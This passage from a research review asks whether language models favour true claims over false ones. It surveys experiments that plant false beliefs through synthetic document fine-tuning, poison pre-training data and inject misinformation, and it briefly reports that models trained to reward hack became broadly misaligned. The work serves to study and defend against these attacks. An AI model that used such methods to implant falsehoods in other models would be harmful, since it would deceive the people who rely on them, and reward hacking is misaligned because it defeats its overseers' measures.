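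Even if the labels did mark false claims, the clustering would be weak. After one false event, the chance that another from the same article is also false is only about 4%, whereas in the toy language a false first claim means the second is almost certainly false too. In MAVEN-Fact, checking one earlier claim would reduce a model's uncertainty about whether the next is true by about 0.0003 bits. If whole articles were either true or false, with the same 2.1% share of false claims, the reduction would be about 0.15 bits, some 500 times more. A model can combine evidence from many earlier claims, so the real benefit could be larger. But if real claims cluster this weakly, the toy language greatly exaggerates the incentive to track truth.

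False claims probably cluster on the internet, since a site that promotes one conspiracy theory often promotes others. Testing this properly would require documents from many kinds of sites, with each claim checked against outside evidence.

### Truth as the majority view

In the toy language, the most common claim is always true. If most texts claimed that a broken mirror brings bad luck, the network would store that as the fact, and a correct statement about mirrors would make it less confident about what follows. The mechanism can explain why a model represents the difference between claims that fit its stored facts and claims that don't, but those facts come from whatever the training text repeats most.

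The mechanism also doesn't help with a plain question. When the network predicts the first attribute in a text, it has no earlier claim to check, so the best it can do is give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ. It answers correctly because most of its training texts give the correct attribute, as frequency matching predicts.

Falsehoods in the toy language are also all random, whereas real ones are often predictable, like the researchers' own example of the flat Earth. A model could memorise a popular myth as well as the truth, much as Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic network worked out both answers. A false claim might then make another specific falsehood more likely, as well as lowering the model's confidence. The toy network can't learn this because its false texts contain no pattern. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not uniform, and Krestnikov later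 compared random errors with consistent ones.

Later probing studies fit parts of the account. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measured how well a single direction separates true from false statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The direction scored 0.94 on 45 pairs of common facts that the model could complete, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.79 on CounterFact, where the model could complete only about a third of sampled statements. This drop would be expected if the model detects truth by comparing a claim with a stored fact, although the common facts may also be easier for other reasons. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, the single direction scored only 0.64, while a probe that could combine many directions scored 0.84. A real model therefore seems to represent truth with more than the single direction that the toy network needs.

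*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that true and false statements become linearly separable at different depths, depending on whether the model can recall the answer or has to reason through several steps. In early layers, probes mostly detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. This fits the idea that a model must retrieve a fact before it can compare a claim with it, but nothing in the toy network corresponds to multi-step reasoning.

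*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the toy network. It finds that some truth directions work across many subjects and others only within one, and that the general ones may play no part in making a model's answers truthful. In the toy network, by contrast, the change in length that lets a probe detect truth also changes the next prediction.

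## 2025–2026: what happens when false documents are added on purpose

Researchers can test whether models favour truth itself, and not just common claims, by training a model on false documents written for the test and checking whether it accepts their claims. If something in training filters out falsehoods, the model should reject the planted ones, and the kinds of claims it rejects should show what the filter depends on. If the filter depends on how reliable a text looks, the model should learn little from documents that open with a warning that they are false. If it depends on consistency with the model's stored knowledge, the model should resist claims that contradict a lot of that knowledge. If the model only matches frequencies, it should accept any claim that appears often enough.

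### Building a world around a false claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test in *Believe It or Not*. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains an existing model on machine-written documents that all presuppose a chosen claim. For each false claim, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true. A language model then listed types of documents that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks. It proposed specific documents of each type, wrote them, and revised them once. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens per claim. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant model, on a mix of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

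Researchers planted 24 false claims in separate copies of the model. The claims had four levels of plausibility, from events too recent for the model to have read about to "egregious" falsehoods that contradict basic science or history.

A model can repeat a claim when asked about it and ignore it everywhere else. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured "belief depth", which covers whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps to the claim when challenged, and whether its activations for the claim resemble those for true statements. One planted claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. To test whether the model used this claim in related tasks, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each response fitted the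 false claim or the true one. The results exclude ambiguous responses.

### Plausible falsehoods take hold

The table summarises the results by grade. The last column refers to a strict test of the model's activations, described below.

| Grade | Example of a planted claim | Used in related tasks | Survives challenge | Distinguishable inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
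| Earlier news | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Yes | Yes | 2 of 5 claims |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often | Often not | Yes |

The claims about events after the training data ended are the weakest evidence, because the original model already treated many of them as plausible. The claims in the next two grades are more informative, because Llama came to act on them even though its training data contradicted them.

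The challenges were fairly severe. In one, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This only slightly lowered its agreement with the false claims. In another, a second model argued against a planted claim for four turns, and the trained model often argued back with details from the invented world.

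Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the model's agreement with planted claims either, whichever method the researchers used to lengthen it. They planted six claims in Qwen3-32B and had it write up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning before answering. The model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one answer, it wrote that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still answered 450°F.

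The egregious claims were more fragile. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find what was false in a text about the law, it identified the law itself, which showed that it could still retrieve the correct answer.

For comparison, Slocum and colleagues put false claims in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) instead of training the model on them. The model used these claims in related tasks too, but often abandoned them when challenged.

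### Truth probes on planted claims

Slocum and colleagues then trained a standard truth probe on 200 general-knowledge statements and applied it to the planted claims. Except on egregious claims, it mostly classified the planted version as true and the correct version as false. But a system prompt had a similar effect on the probe, even though the model gave up those claims under pressure. A standard truth probe may therefore detect what a model treats as true in the current context, whether or not the model will maintain it later.

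In the stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes to label the planted falsehoods as false and genuine facts as true, leaving out one topic at a time for testing. This method had a good chance of finding any direction in the activations that separated planted falsehoods from real knowledge. The probes separated most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier news.

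A claim can be distinguishable without the model representing it as false. The researchers found that one of these probes relied partly on how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than web pages do, so the probe may have detected their style.

### Number, variety and reputation

Models typically began to agree with a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Egregious claims required more documents and more variety among them. For one egregious claim, agreement fell from 80% to 50% when Slocum and colleagues repeated 2,000 documents many times instead of using 40,000 different ones. Repetition reduced agreement with plausible claims only slightly.

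Variety also affected how widely the model used a claim. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, increasing the number of distinct prompts used to generate them barely changed the answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved performance on tasks that required the model to connect the claim with other knowledge.

The best predictor of success was the probability the original model gave to the false answer when choosing between it and the true one. This accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. If a filter exists, it seems to favour claims that fit earlier training, so a surprising truth should be as hard to teach the model as an equally surprising falsehood.

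The apparent reputation of a source made almost no difference when Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were real and respected, invented, or absent. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced agreement somewhat on a few tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments in which models learned to trust tagged sources, but those models could learn from the training data which tags marked reliable definitions. Here, no source had been wrong about anything, and every document agreed. Removing contradictions between the documents and stating the claim more directly helped implant it much more than making the documents look realistic did. Planted claims like this are coherent errors, which Krestnikov later compared with random errors in mathematics.

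Larger models agreed with the planted false claims at least as often as smaller ones did, across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

### Warnings at the top of the page

Slocum and colleagues also put a warning at the top of every document, saying that it was synthetic and that someone had inserted it into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version pointed out which parts were untrue. Both versions reduced models' agreement with egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. A more conspicuous warning that the document was a fake from "Makebelievistan" also had little or no effect on the more plausible claims.

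When the researchers showed the model a document with a warning and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily identified it as false, but it didn't apply this ability in training. This may be because, after the warning, the training objective still requires the model to predict several hundred tokens of text that treats the claim as true, and storing the claim makes those tokens easier to predict. Storing the claim as true only in documents with a warning would lower the loss equally well, but the results show that the model didn't confine the claim this way.

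An instruction to pretend did confine it. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt gave the false facts, said they were false and told the model to pretend they were true. Without this prompt, the model no longer agreed with the claims at any grade. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. This fits the persona hypothesis. The same instruction worked much less well at the top of documents than in conversations.

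These results are a problem for the idea that models learn from labels such as a fact-checker's verdict. A page that quotes a myth at length beneath the word "false" might teach the myth, though real fact-checks also give the correct answer. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes fine-tuning models on falsehoods that are each marked as false and followed by a correction. These examples would make up 5–10% of the fine-tuning text. Unlike a warning alone, the correction gives the model a competing true statement to predict.

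### Changing the share of false text

In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, no document gave the correct version of the planted claim. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, mixed true and false versions in known proportions. They chose 52 well-established facts and paired each with a plausible false version, such as the tiger being the fastest animal instead of the cheetah. They wrote both versions in several styles, including encyclopaedia entries, news and forum posts. They then continued pre-training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on these texts alone.

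When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27–33% of the time, and at 90% and above, more than 55%, reaching about 64% in the largest model. Usually 25–35% of answers matched neither version, and this share changed little with the mix. If we leave those answers out and take typical values, the false version made up about 10%, 43% and 85% of the rest at these three levels.

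These shares are close to what frequency matching predicts. The models had learned the correct answers in their original pre-training, but this gave those answers only a small advantage once the new text was evenly split. Most of the probability that the correct answer lost went to the competing answer, so the false text did not mainly make the models uncertain.

A model's preference often stayed stable over many checkpoints and then switched within a short stretch of training. When models were trained only on false text, their preference shifted visibly after about 1,000 steps, or at most a million tokens across all 52 facts. Slocum and colleagues needed at least that many tokens for a single claim, but their claims were more complex and half of their training text was ordinary web pages.

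To find where in the network the preference changed, Churina and colleagues decoded each layer's activations as if they were the final output. In the 36-layer, 3-billion-parameter model, the false answer overtook the true one mainly from layer 25 onwards. They then copied activations from the original model into the retrained one, one layer at a time. Copying them in early layers had little effect, but copying them in late layers restored the correct preference in up to 57% of flipped cases. Stronger false preferences were harder to reverse.

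This suggests that retraining left much of the processing in the model's earlier layers unchanged and mainly affected how it selected an answer. But the decoding method can miss an answer that an early layer stores in a different form, and some answers flipped as early as layer 9.

Training on nothing but 52 facts also damaged the models. After about 1,000 steps, the models trained on false text still gave the false answers, but their explanations became repeated fragments and their scores on a test of everyday reasoning fell sharply. Continued training without false text did much less harm, so the proportions are more informative than the exact rates.

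### A false answer that does not reach decisions

A model may change its answer to a question without changing anything that depends on the answer. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested this by training eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. For comparison, they trained copies of the models on matching true statements.

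Afterwards, the models preferred the false capital to the true one in 96–100% of direct comparisons. They then played a game in which the capital is one of eight cities. The model answers seven yes–no questions, each about whether the capital is among four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often for models trained on false statements than for models trained on true ones. It also sometimes picked other wrong cities. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy was 26 points lower, but the false capital accounted for only 10 of those points, probably because a mixture of true and false answers pointed to a third city.

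The contrast with the cake-baking model fits Slocum and colleagues' finding about variety. Training on short statements of a single claim changes the model's answer to a direct question, while training on thousands of varied documents also connects the claim to the model's other knowledge. The experiments differ in too many ways to settle whether variety explains the contrast. For example, the capital of France is much better established than most of the claims Slocum and colleagues used.

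Tian and Rizoiu's second experiment used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales reported legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on text in which these posts made up 1.76% of the tokens, then asked it for summaries and public briefings about the fires. The model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text.

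Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the figure of 183, so a test that checks only the number would miss more than half of them. To see which part of the posts mattered, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but described the cases as arson arrests produced the arrest claim in 58% of answers. Passages with the inflated number and accurate legal wording never produced it. The experiment covers one story, with three training runs per condition, but it shows that a small share of false text can affect open-ended answers when little else in the new training text contradicts it.

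### Facts with well-known neighbours

Egregious claims may be fragile because they conflict with so many other facts. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, much of what a model has learned about planets and tides would also be wrong. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined the related question of whether a correct answer is more stable when the model also knows the facts around it.

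They collected 2,000 facts that don't change over time and wrote an average of about eight related questions for each. For a fact about a mathematician's post at an institution, these might concern the rest of the person's career. Their neighbour-consistency score is:

S = p* × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p* is the share of sampled answers to the main question that are correct, p₁ to pₘ are the corresponding shares for the m related questions, and the exponent turns their product into a geometric average. A single related question that the model usually gets wrong therefore lowers the score sharply. If p* is 1 and the related questions score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, S is about 0.50, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.68.

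Xu and colleagues then tried to mislead four models on facts that each had answered correctly in all 30 samples. In one test, the prompt showed other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer or discussing a plausible alternative. The table compares results for the 35% of facts with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest when the prompt contained one misleading item.

| Model | Fall in accuracy, high score | Fall in accuracy, low score |
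|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo2-32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

Well-connected facts were more stable in every model, although the misleading prompts still changed the models' answers about many of them. The gap did not shrink consistently in larger models. This is only a correlation, so a third factor could explain it. For example, the training text may repeat well-connected facts more often.

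The researchers also taught 100 new facts to Qwen2.5-32B using a method meant to make the facts more stable. They trained the model to give the same answer whether the question stood alone or followed a passage of related or irrelevant text. Its accuracy under misleading prompts was 61%, compared with 31% and 33% when it was taught the facts in two ordinary ways. But the method rewards the model for ignoring context, so the gain doesn't show that links between facts make a model resistant to misleading prompts.

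Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar obstacle to changing how a model connects ideas. Late in pre-training, they added documents that described reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as acceptable. The resulting models described reward hacking favourably. But when the researchers then trained them to do it, the models still became broadly misaligned, as if they continued to associate it with bad behaviour. Jose and Stastny conclude that planted documents can reliably create new associations but not reliably override existing ones, and that trying to override them has unpredictable effects.

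### False facts placed in the prompt

A false claim in a prompt is normally easier to dislodge than one a model learned in training. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make prompted claims equally hard to dislodge. They generated about 10,000 false facts and a few hundred documents for each, then trained Qwen3-8B to predict each document after seeing its false fact in a labelled field at the start. They then put new false facts in the same field and used the model as an ordinary chatbot.

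A response counted as belief only if it relied on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model often went along with the false fact too, but it nearly always attributed the fact to the prompt. Training mostly removed this attribution.

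Sutradhar and Roger also decoded activations from the middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "incorrect". In the original model, these terms appeared much more often when the prompt contained a false fact, but in the retrained model they appeared no more often for false facts than for true ones. Further training can therefore weaken a model's tendency to keep a claim separate from its own knowledge, even for claims the training never included.

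The planted beliefs remained shallower than those from ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning, and the model gave them up more often when a user pushed back. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the model showed less belief in false facts from two public datasets. In another version, the researchers directly rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt. They warn that this makes their measure of belief less reliable, because the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the prompt.

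### Planting falsehoods during pre-training

All of these experiments started with models that had already learned a great deal from ordinary text. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, instead planted falsehoods from the beginning. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from planted dialogues scattered at random through the text. The dialogues favoured one product in each of 50 product comparisons and gave the wrong answer to 50 factual comparisons, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. The researchers then gave the models post-training to make them helpful and harmless.

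When the same questions were reworded, these assistants still favoured the planted answers more often than assistants trained without the dialogues. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California. If the planted text was spread evenly, each comparison received about a million tokens, at the lower end of what Slocum and colleagues needed.

The result shows that models can learn plausible falsehoods mixed into ordinary pre-training text and retain them after later training for helpfulness. It doesn't show whether the truth has any advantage, because Zhang and colleagues did not control how many documents gave the correct comparison. Few web pages directly compare the areas of Texas and California, so the planted dialogues may have far outnumbered the pages that do. The researchers also trained their models for only about 5% as long as a full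 run for that design. They expect that learning from scratch may differ considerably from fine-tuning a finished model.

Most falsehoods on the web are less likely to shape a model's answers than planted ones. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, half of the training text concerned one claim, every document about it agreed, and all of the text came after the original training. The timing may matter because Wen and colleagues found signs that recent training data can determine which of two competing rules a model follows. A popular myth is instead spread throughout pre-training, along with pages that correct it and pages about related facts. Churina and colleagues' mixture, in which one text in ten was false, is closer to that situation, and the false answer remained rare.

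Tian and Rizoiu's attempts to repair their models show the importance of text that contradicts the false statements. More training on text that left out the affected countries did not weaken the false capitals. In one experiment, the model went from giving the false city on 121 of 165 prompts to giving it on 146. Training on the true statements restored the correct answer in 96–100% of direct comparisons. However, where false statements had replaced the true ones, the repaired models picked the right city in only 11% of games, about the same as guessing. Models that had never seen the false statements reached 88% after the same extra training. Where the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they usually do on the web, the repaired models picked the right city 83% of the time, with no consistent difference from models that had seen only true statements.

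## 2026: training on correct and false answers in equal numbers

Most of the planted documents were consistent with each other, and when Churina and colleagues mixed true and false versions evenly, their models came close to matching those proportions. Falsehoods that follow no pattern might influence models less. In March 2026, Krestnikov tested this by training models from scratch on mathematics problems with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, varying only the kind of error. Correct solutions were not in the majority, and no style or source marked them as reliable, so if a model still favoured them, there would have to be another explanation.

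The first version of the paper reported a strong preference for correct solutions when the errors were random. A later revision traced most of that preference to the scoring method. The remaining preference is small and depends on whether the model can predict the errors.

### Truth as the shorter description

A model that predicts text can also compress it. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/16 takes 4 bits. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these lengths, so a model with a lower loss encodes the text in fewer bits. *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* argues that pre-training brings language models close to the best possible compression for predicting what comes next.

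The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, recommends the explanation of some data that minimises this total:

L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to encode the data with the model's help. A rule is worth including in the model if it saves more bits in encoding the data than it takes to state.

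Suppose a text contains 1,000 algebra problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution. A model that contains the rules of algebra can generate all the correct answers, so it needs no further bits for them. If each wrong answer is a random choice from 16 possibilities, no rule can shorten the list, and the wrong answers take 4 bits each, or 4,000 in total. But if every wrong answer follows a single false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, the wrong answers also need no further bits once the model has stored that rule. In both cases the model also needs 1 bit per solution to mark it as correct or wrong.

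Krestnikov originally hypothesised that training favours whichever set of answers has the shorter description. On this view, a model learns true answers rather than scattered errors because the true answers are consistent, so they have no advantage over false answers that are also consistent.

But a shorter description does not by itself imply a higher probability. Half of the solutions in the text are correct, so the model with the lowest possible loss gives the correct solution a probability of one half, whatever the errors look like. The hypothesis must therefore be about real networks, which have limited capacity and training and might learn a compact rule more fully than scattered exceptions. Krestnikov describes the argument as one about an idealised learner, not a theorem about how networks train.

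### Random errors and a consistent false rule

The training text covered four kinds of problem: multi-step arithmetic, factoring, solving equations and differentiation. A program wrote each solution as a series of steps in English. The main experiment used 5,000 different problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

For random errors, the program replaced a step with a plausible miscalculation. For example, it might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. For coherent errors, it applied the same false rule to every problem of a given type. The networks had 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, and later experiments used networks with up to 3.08 billion.

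Krestnikov first measured preference by pairwise accuracy, the share of problems for which the model gave a correct solution a higher probability than a wrong one. With random errors, accuracy rose from 65% in the smallest network to 85% in the largest. With coherent errors, it stayed between 44% and 51%.

Another experiment used several false rules, with one chosen at random for each problem. Accuracy was about 47% with one false rule, 78% with two and 88% with ten. These results seemed to support the compression argument very well, because a model needs one extra bit per problem to record which of two rules applies, and about 3.3 extra bits when there are ten.

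### Why the truth won every comparison

Pairwise accuracy is a flawed measure because it can produce the same pattern even when a model has no preference for truth. Half of the solutions are correct, so a model that matches frequencies exactly gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5. If there are N possible errors and the model can't tell which one will appear, it divides the other half equally among them, giving each 0.5/N.

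| Possible errors | Correct answer | Each error | Pairwise result | Correct answer's share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Correct answer always wins | 50% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | Correct answer always wins | 50% |

When half the training answers are correct and the rest are split evenly among the possible errors, a model that matches these frequencies exactly gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5. Each error gets 0.25 if there are two possible errors and 0.05 if there are ten. In both cases the model scores 100% on pairwise accuracy, which compares the correct answer with one error at a time, even though the correct answer is no more likely than the errors combined. The same splitting of probability among errors lets greedy decoding produce the correct answer even when most texts are wrong.

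The revised paper instead calculates the correct answer's share of the probability over everything the error generator could have produced:

share = p(correct) / [p(correct) + p(error 1) + … + p(error N)]

A model that matches frequencies now scores 50% for any N. It also scores 50% if it has memorised the particular error in its training text, because that error then accounts for the other 50%. Calculating the share requires a complete list of the possible errors, which a program can generate for these problems but nobody could compile for ordinary writing.

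On this measure, the gain from having several false rules disappeared. The correct answer's share was 47.9% with one false rule and 47.8% with two, although pairwise accuracy was about 30 points higher with two. With ten false rules, the share fell to 38.7%.

### The corrected results

The table gives the results for random errors after Krestnikov repeated the main experiment. It also gives results for a second training text in which each problem appeared with either a correct or a wrong solution, but not both.

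| Parameters | Pairwise accuracy, both solutions | Share, both solutions | Share, one solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% | 50.2% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 57.6% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 59.0% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 59.4% |

At 86 million parameters, the model gave the correct answer about 59% of the probability on both texts, 9 points more than frequency matching predicts. The advantage had appeared to be 37 points when measured by pairwise accuracy. When the false answers followed a coherent rule, a model of this size gave the correct answer 48.8% if each problem had both solutions and 50.1% if it had one, so it did not favor the correct answer.

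The smaller models' low shares can arise without any preference for falsehoods, because a network that can't do the calculation spreads its probability over many wrong answers, which together can outweigh the correct one. To measure this effect, Krestnikov trained networks on text with no false solutions and calculated the share in the same way. It should have been 100%, but it was 99.7% at 86 million parameters and only 64.1% at 3.5 million. The measure therefore underestimates small models and could hide a slight preference for truth in them. The experiment with several rules used only the smallest network, so it is no longer evidence for a preference, but it can't rule one out.

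The share is also limited at every size because it leaves out any probability the model gives to text other than the correct answer and the listed errors. If a model failed to learn which errors were possible and put some of their probability on other text, the correct answer's share would rise without the answer itself becoming more probable.

When the networks wrote their own solutions with greedy decoding, those trained with random errors solved more problems at every size than those trained with coherent errors. At 86 million parameters, the figures were 52.8% and 35.5% of 500 problems. A user would notice this difference, but it could also arise because probability is split among the different random errors, so it does not show that the networks assign correct answers more than their share of the probability.

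### Errors with a pattern the model can learn

A further experiment kept the same set of possible errors but varied how predictable the choice among them was. The wrong result of a multiplication was the correct product plus an offset. In the easiest version to learn, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten fixed offsets was used, so all problems in which that number ended in 7, for example, had the same offset. Harder versions used the last digits of two or three numbers. Another used the sum of all the visible numbers, a pattern that no network learned. Krestnikov tested the models on new problems and scored them against the full set of about 17 possible errors.

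| How the program chose the error | Share, 474 million parameters | Share, 3.08 billion | Correct answer against the chosen error alone, 474 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% | |
| Same rule for every problem | 49.9% | 49.3% | |
| From one digit | 43.4% | 43.7% | 65.1% |
| From two digits | 49.2% | | 88.6% |
| From three digits | 48.8% | | 91.6% |
| From the sum of all visible numbers | 54.8% | 54.6% | 92.9% |

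The last column measures how well the model had learned the pattern. The figure would be 50% if the model had learned the pattern completely and matched frequencies, and about 91% if it knew only the list of ten offsets. The model therefore partly learned the one-digit pattern and hardly learned the others.

The score for the correct answer was a few points above 50% when the errors were unpredictable, and below 50% when they followed the pattern that the model could partly learn. The results were similar in all five models, which ranged from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Models of these sizes trained without false solutions scored at least 96%, so the measure's bias against small models can't explain much of the drop.

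Even with the one-digit pattern, the correct answer was more probable than the error the program had chosen. If we treat the averages as one typical problem, the correct answer had about 43% of the probability, the chosen error about 23%, and the other possible errors the remaining third. A share below 50% therefore doesn't mean that the model would usually give the false answer.

Why the share fell is unclear. The model may have moved toward the false system, or it may have become less confident in the correct answer because it had learned the multiplication less well. Krestnikov kept only the ratios between the probabilities and deleted the models, so the existing data can't distinguish between these explanations. The models trained on random errors were also given different problems from those trained on learnable errors, although the same program generated both sets. Repeating the experiment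 with identical problems and saving the full probabilities would address both difficulties.

### Does the length of the false rule matter?

A pattern that a model can learn also takes less space to store, so the experiment above doesn't separate predictability from compression. Another test kept the false rule deterministic but varied its length, so that it needed 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored numbers. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, whereas it should have grown with each step if training filtered out falsehoods in proportion to their complexity. The share rose only when the correct answer was compared with a single error, from 55.6% to 71.8%, because the longer lists were harder to learn and the models spread their probability over more errors.

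Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that preference for truth increases with the complexity of the falsehood. The revision also withdraws the claims that this preference exists at every model size and that models actively prefer coherent errors to the truth. Small models had scored below 50% against coherent errors, but the false solutions were about half a token shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to be more probable. The scores moved close to 50% when both solutions had the same length.

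The rule with only one stored number is an exception to the main finding. Although the rule is consistently false, the correct answer's share against it was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 63.0% at 12 million. Each problem had only one possible error, so a split among different errors can't explain the result. Some consistent false rules evidently do worse than others, and Krestnikov has no explanation for which ones.

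A false rule may do worse when its consequences conflict with other calculations. In a variant of the coherent condition, the problems included steps that checked results against another kind of task. Pairwise accuracy rose from 47% to 71% in the smallest network and from 51% to 60% in the largest. This resembles the finding that planted claims are more fragile when they contradict basic science. But the revised paper doesn't give the share for this variant, so the added steps may simply have created more ways to be wrong.

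The revision still offers compression as an interpretation of the contrast between random and coherent errors, but no longer presents it as something the experiments measured. An attempt to measure it with the file-compression program gzip was inconclusive. Across nine conditions, pairwise accuracy tended to be higher where the correct solutions compressed better than the wrong ones. But four conditions used several false rules, which make the wrong solutions more varied and also inflate pairwise accuracy.

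### When the numbers are unequal

In the main experiments, models didn't favor correct solutions over ones that followed a coherent false rule, so a small change in how often each appears in training should determine which they prefer. When 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, the smallest network preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. That figure rose to 85% when 70% of the solutions followed the false rule, and to 90% when 80% did. Each problem had only one false solution, so the scoring fault doesn't affect these figures.

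They also don't mean that the model exaggerated the majority's share of the text. Pairwise accuracy measures how often the model prefers the correct solution, not how strongly. A model that perfectly matched the frequencies in its training text would therefore choose the false solution in every pair once it made up more than half of the text. The small network followed the majority less reliably than that.

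For random errors, Krestnikov trained networks with 86 million parameters on one correct solution and one, two or four different wrong ones for each problem.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Expected from frequency | Actual share | Actual share, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

The models gave the correct answer more often than its share of the training text would predict, even when wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones by four to one. Each row of results comes from only two training runs, and the size of the advantage changed when the comparison included only solutions of equal length. The safest conclusion is that adding more random errors did not remove the advantage.

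### False names in Wikipedia articles

To test the idea outside mathematics, Krestnikov took 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia and replaced the names and numbers in them. In the coherent version, each replacement was the same everywhere, so France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. In the random version, a program chose a new replacement of the same type each time. The networks trained on equal numbers of original and altered paragraphs.

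The models preferred the original to the coherent version in 46–49% of pairs, so a consistent set of false names did as well as the real ones, even in ordinary prose. They preferred the original to the random version in 70–72% of pairs, which the first draft of the paper presented as evidence that the preference for truth extends to natural text. The revision draws no conclusion from this result. Each paragraph had about eight altered names or numbers, so there were an enormous number of possible false versions, each very improbable. Even a model that only matched frequencies would have preferred the original in almost every pair.

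When a paragraph contains a single name, all the alternatives can be listed, but there are about 2,800 on average. Even a network trained solely on real paragraphs gave the correct name only 5.6% of the listed names' total probability, so this share is not a useful measure for these paragraphs. It is still unknown whether models favour facts over scattered factual errors when both are equally frequent.

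The experiment by Abreu and colleagues, which used simulated experts who made random errors, provides a partial answer. The model's accuracy stayed close to the experts' at a temperature of 1, where accuracy measures the total probability the model assigns to the truth without listing the errors. So when the facts were arbitrary and the errors were scattered, the model assigned the truth little more probability than its share of the text. This is consistent with a preference for truth that depends on rules, since no rule generates the facts in that experiment.

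### Which other results the fault affects

The fault can appear whenever researchers draw errors from a large pool and compare the truth with only one of them. It does not affect experiments with only one false answer per question, because the probability of a false answer is not split among several alternatives. Joshi and colleagues gave every arithmetic operator exactly two readings, Li and colleagues wrote two versions of each invented person's life, and Churina and colleagues paired each fact with one falsehood. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) uses the same design to study conflicting facts inside a model, with pairs of biographies that differ in one detail.

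The experiments with chess players and simulated experts do depend on splitting, but the researchers presented it as the explanation. Zhang and colleagues also proved that splitting can occur with a single player. If the player chooses a random move most of the time and the best move otherwise, the best move is still the most probable, and a model trained on that player's games can outperform the player when sampled at a low temperature.

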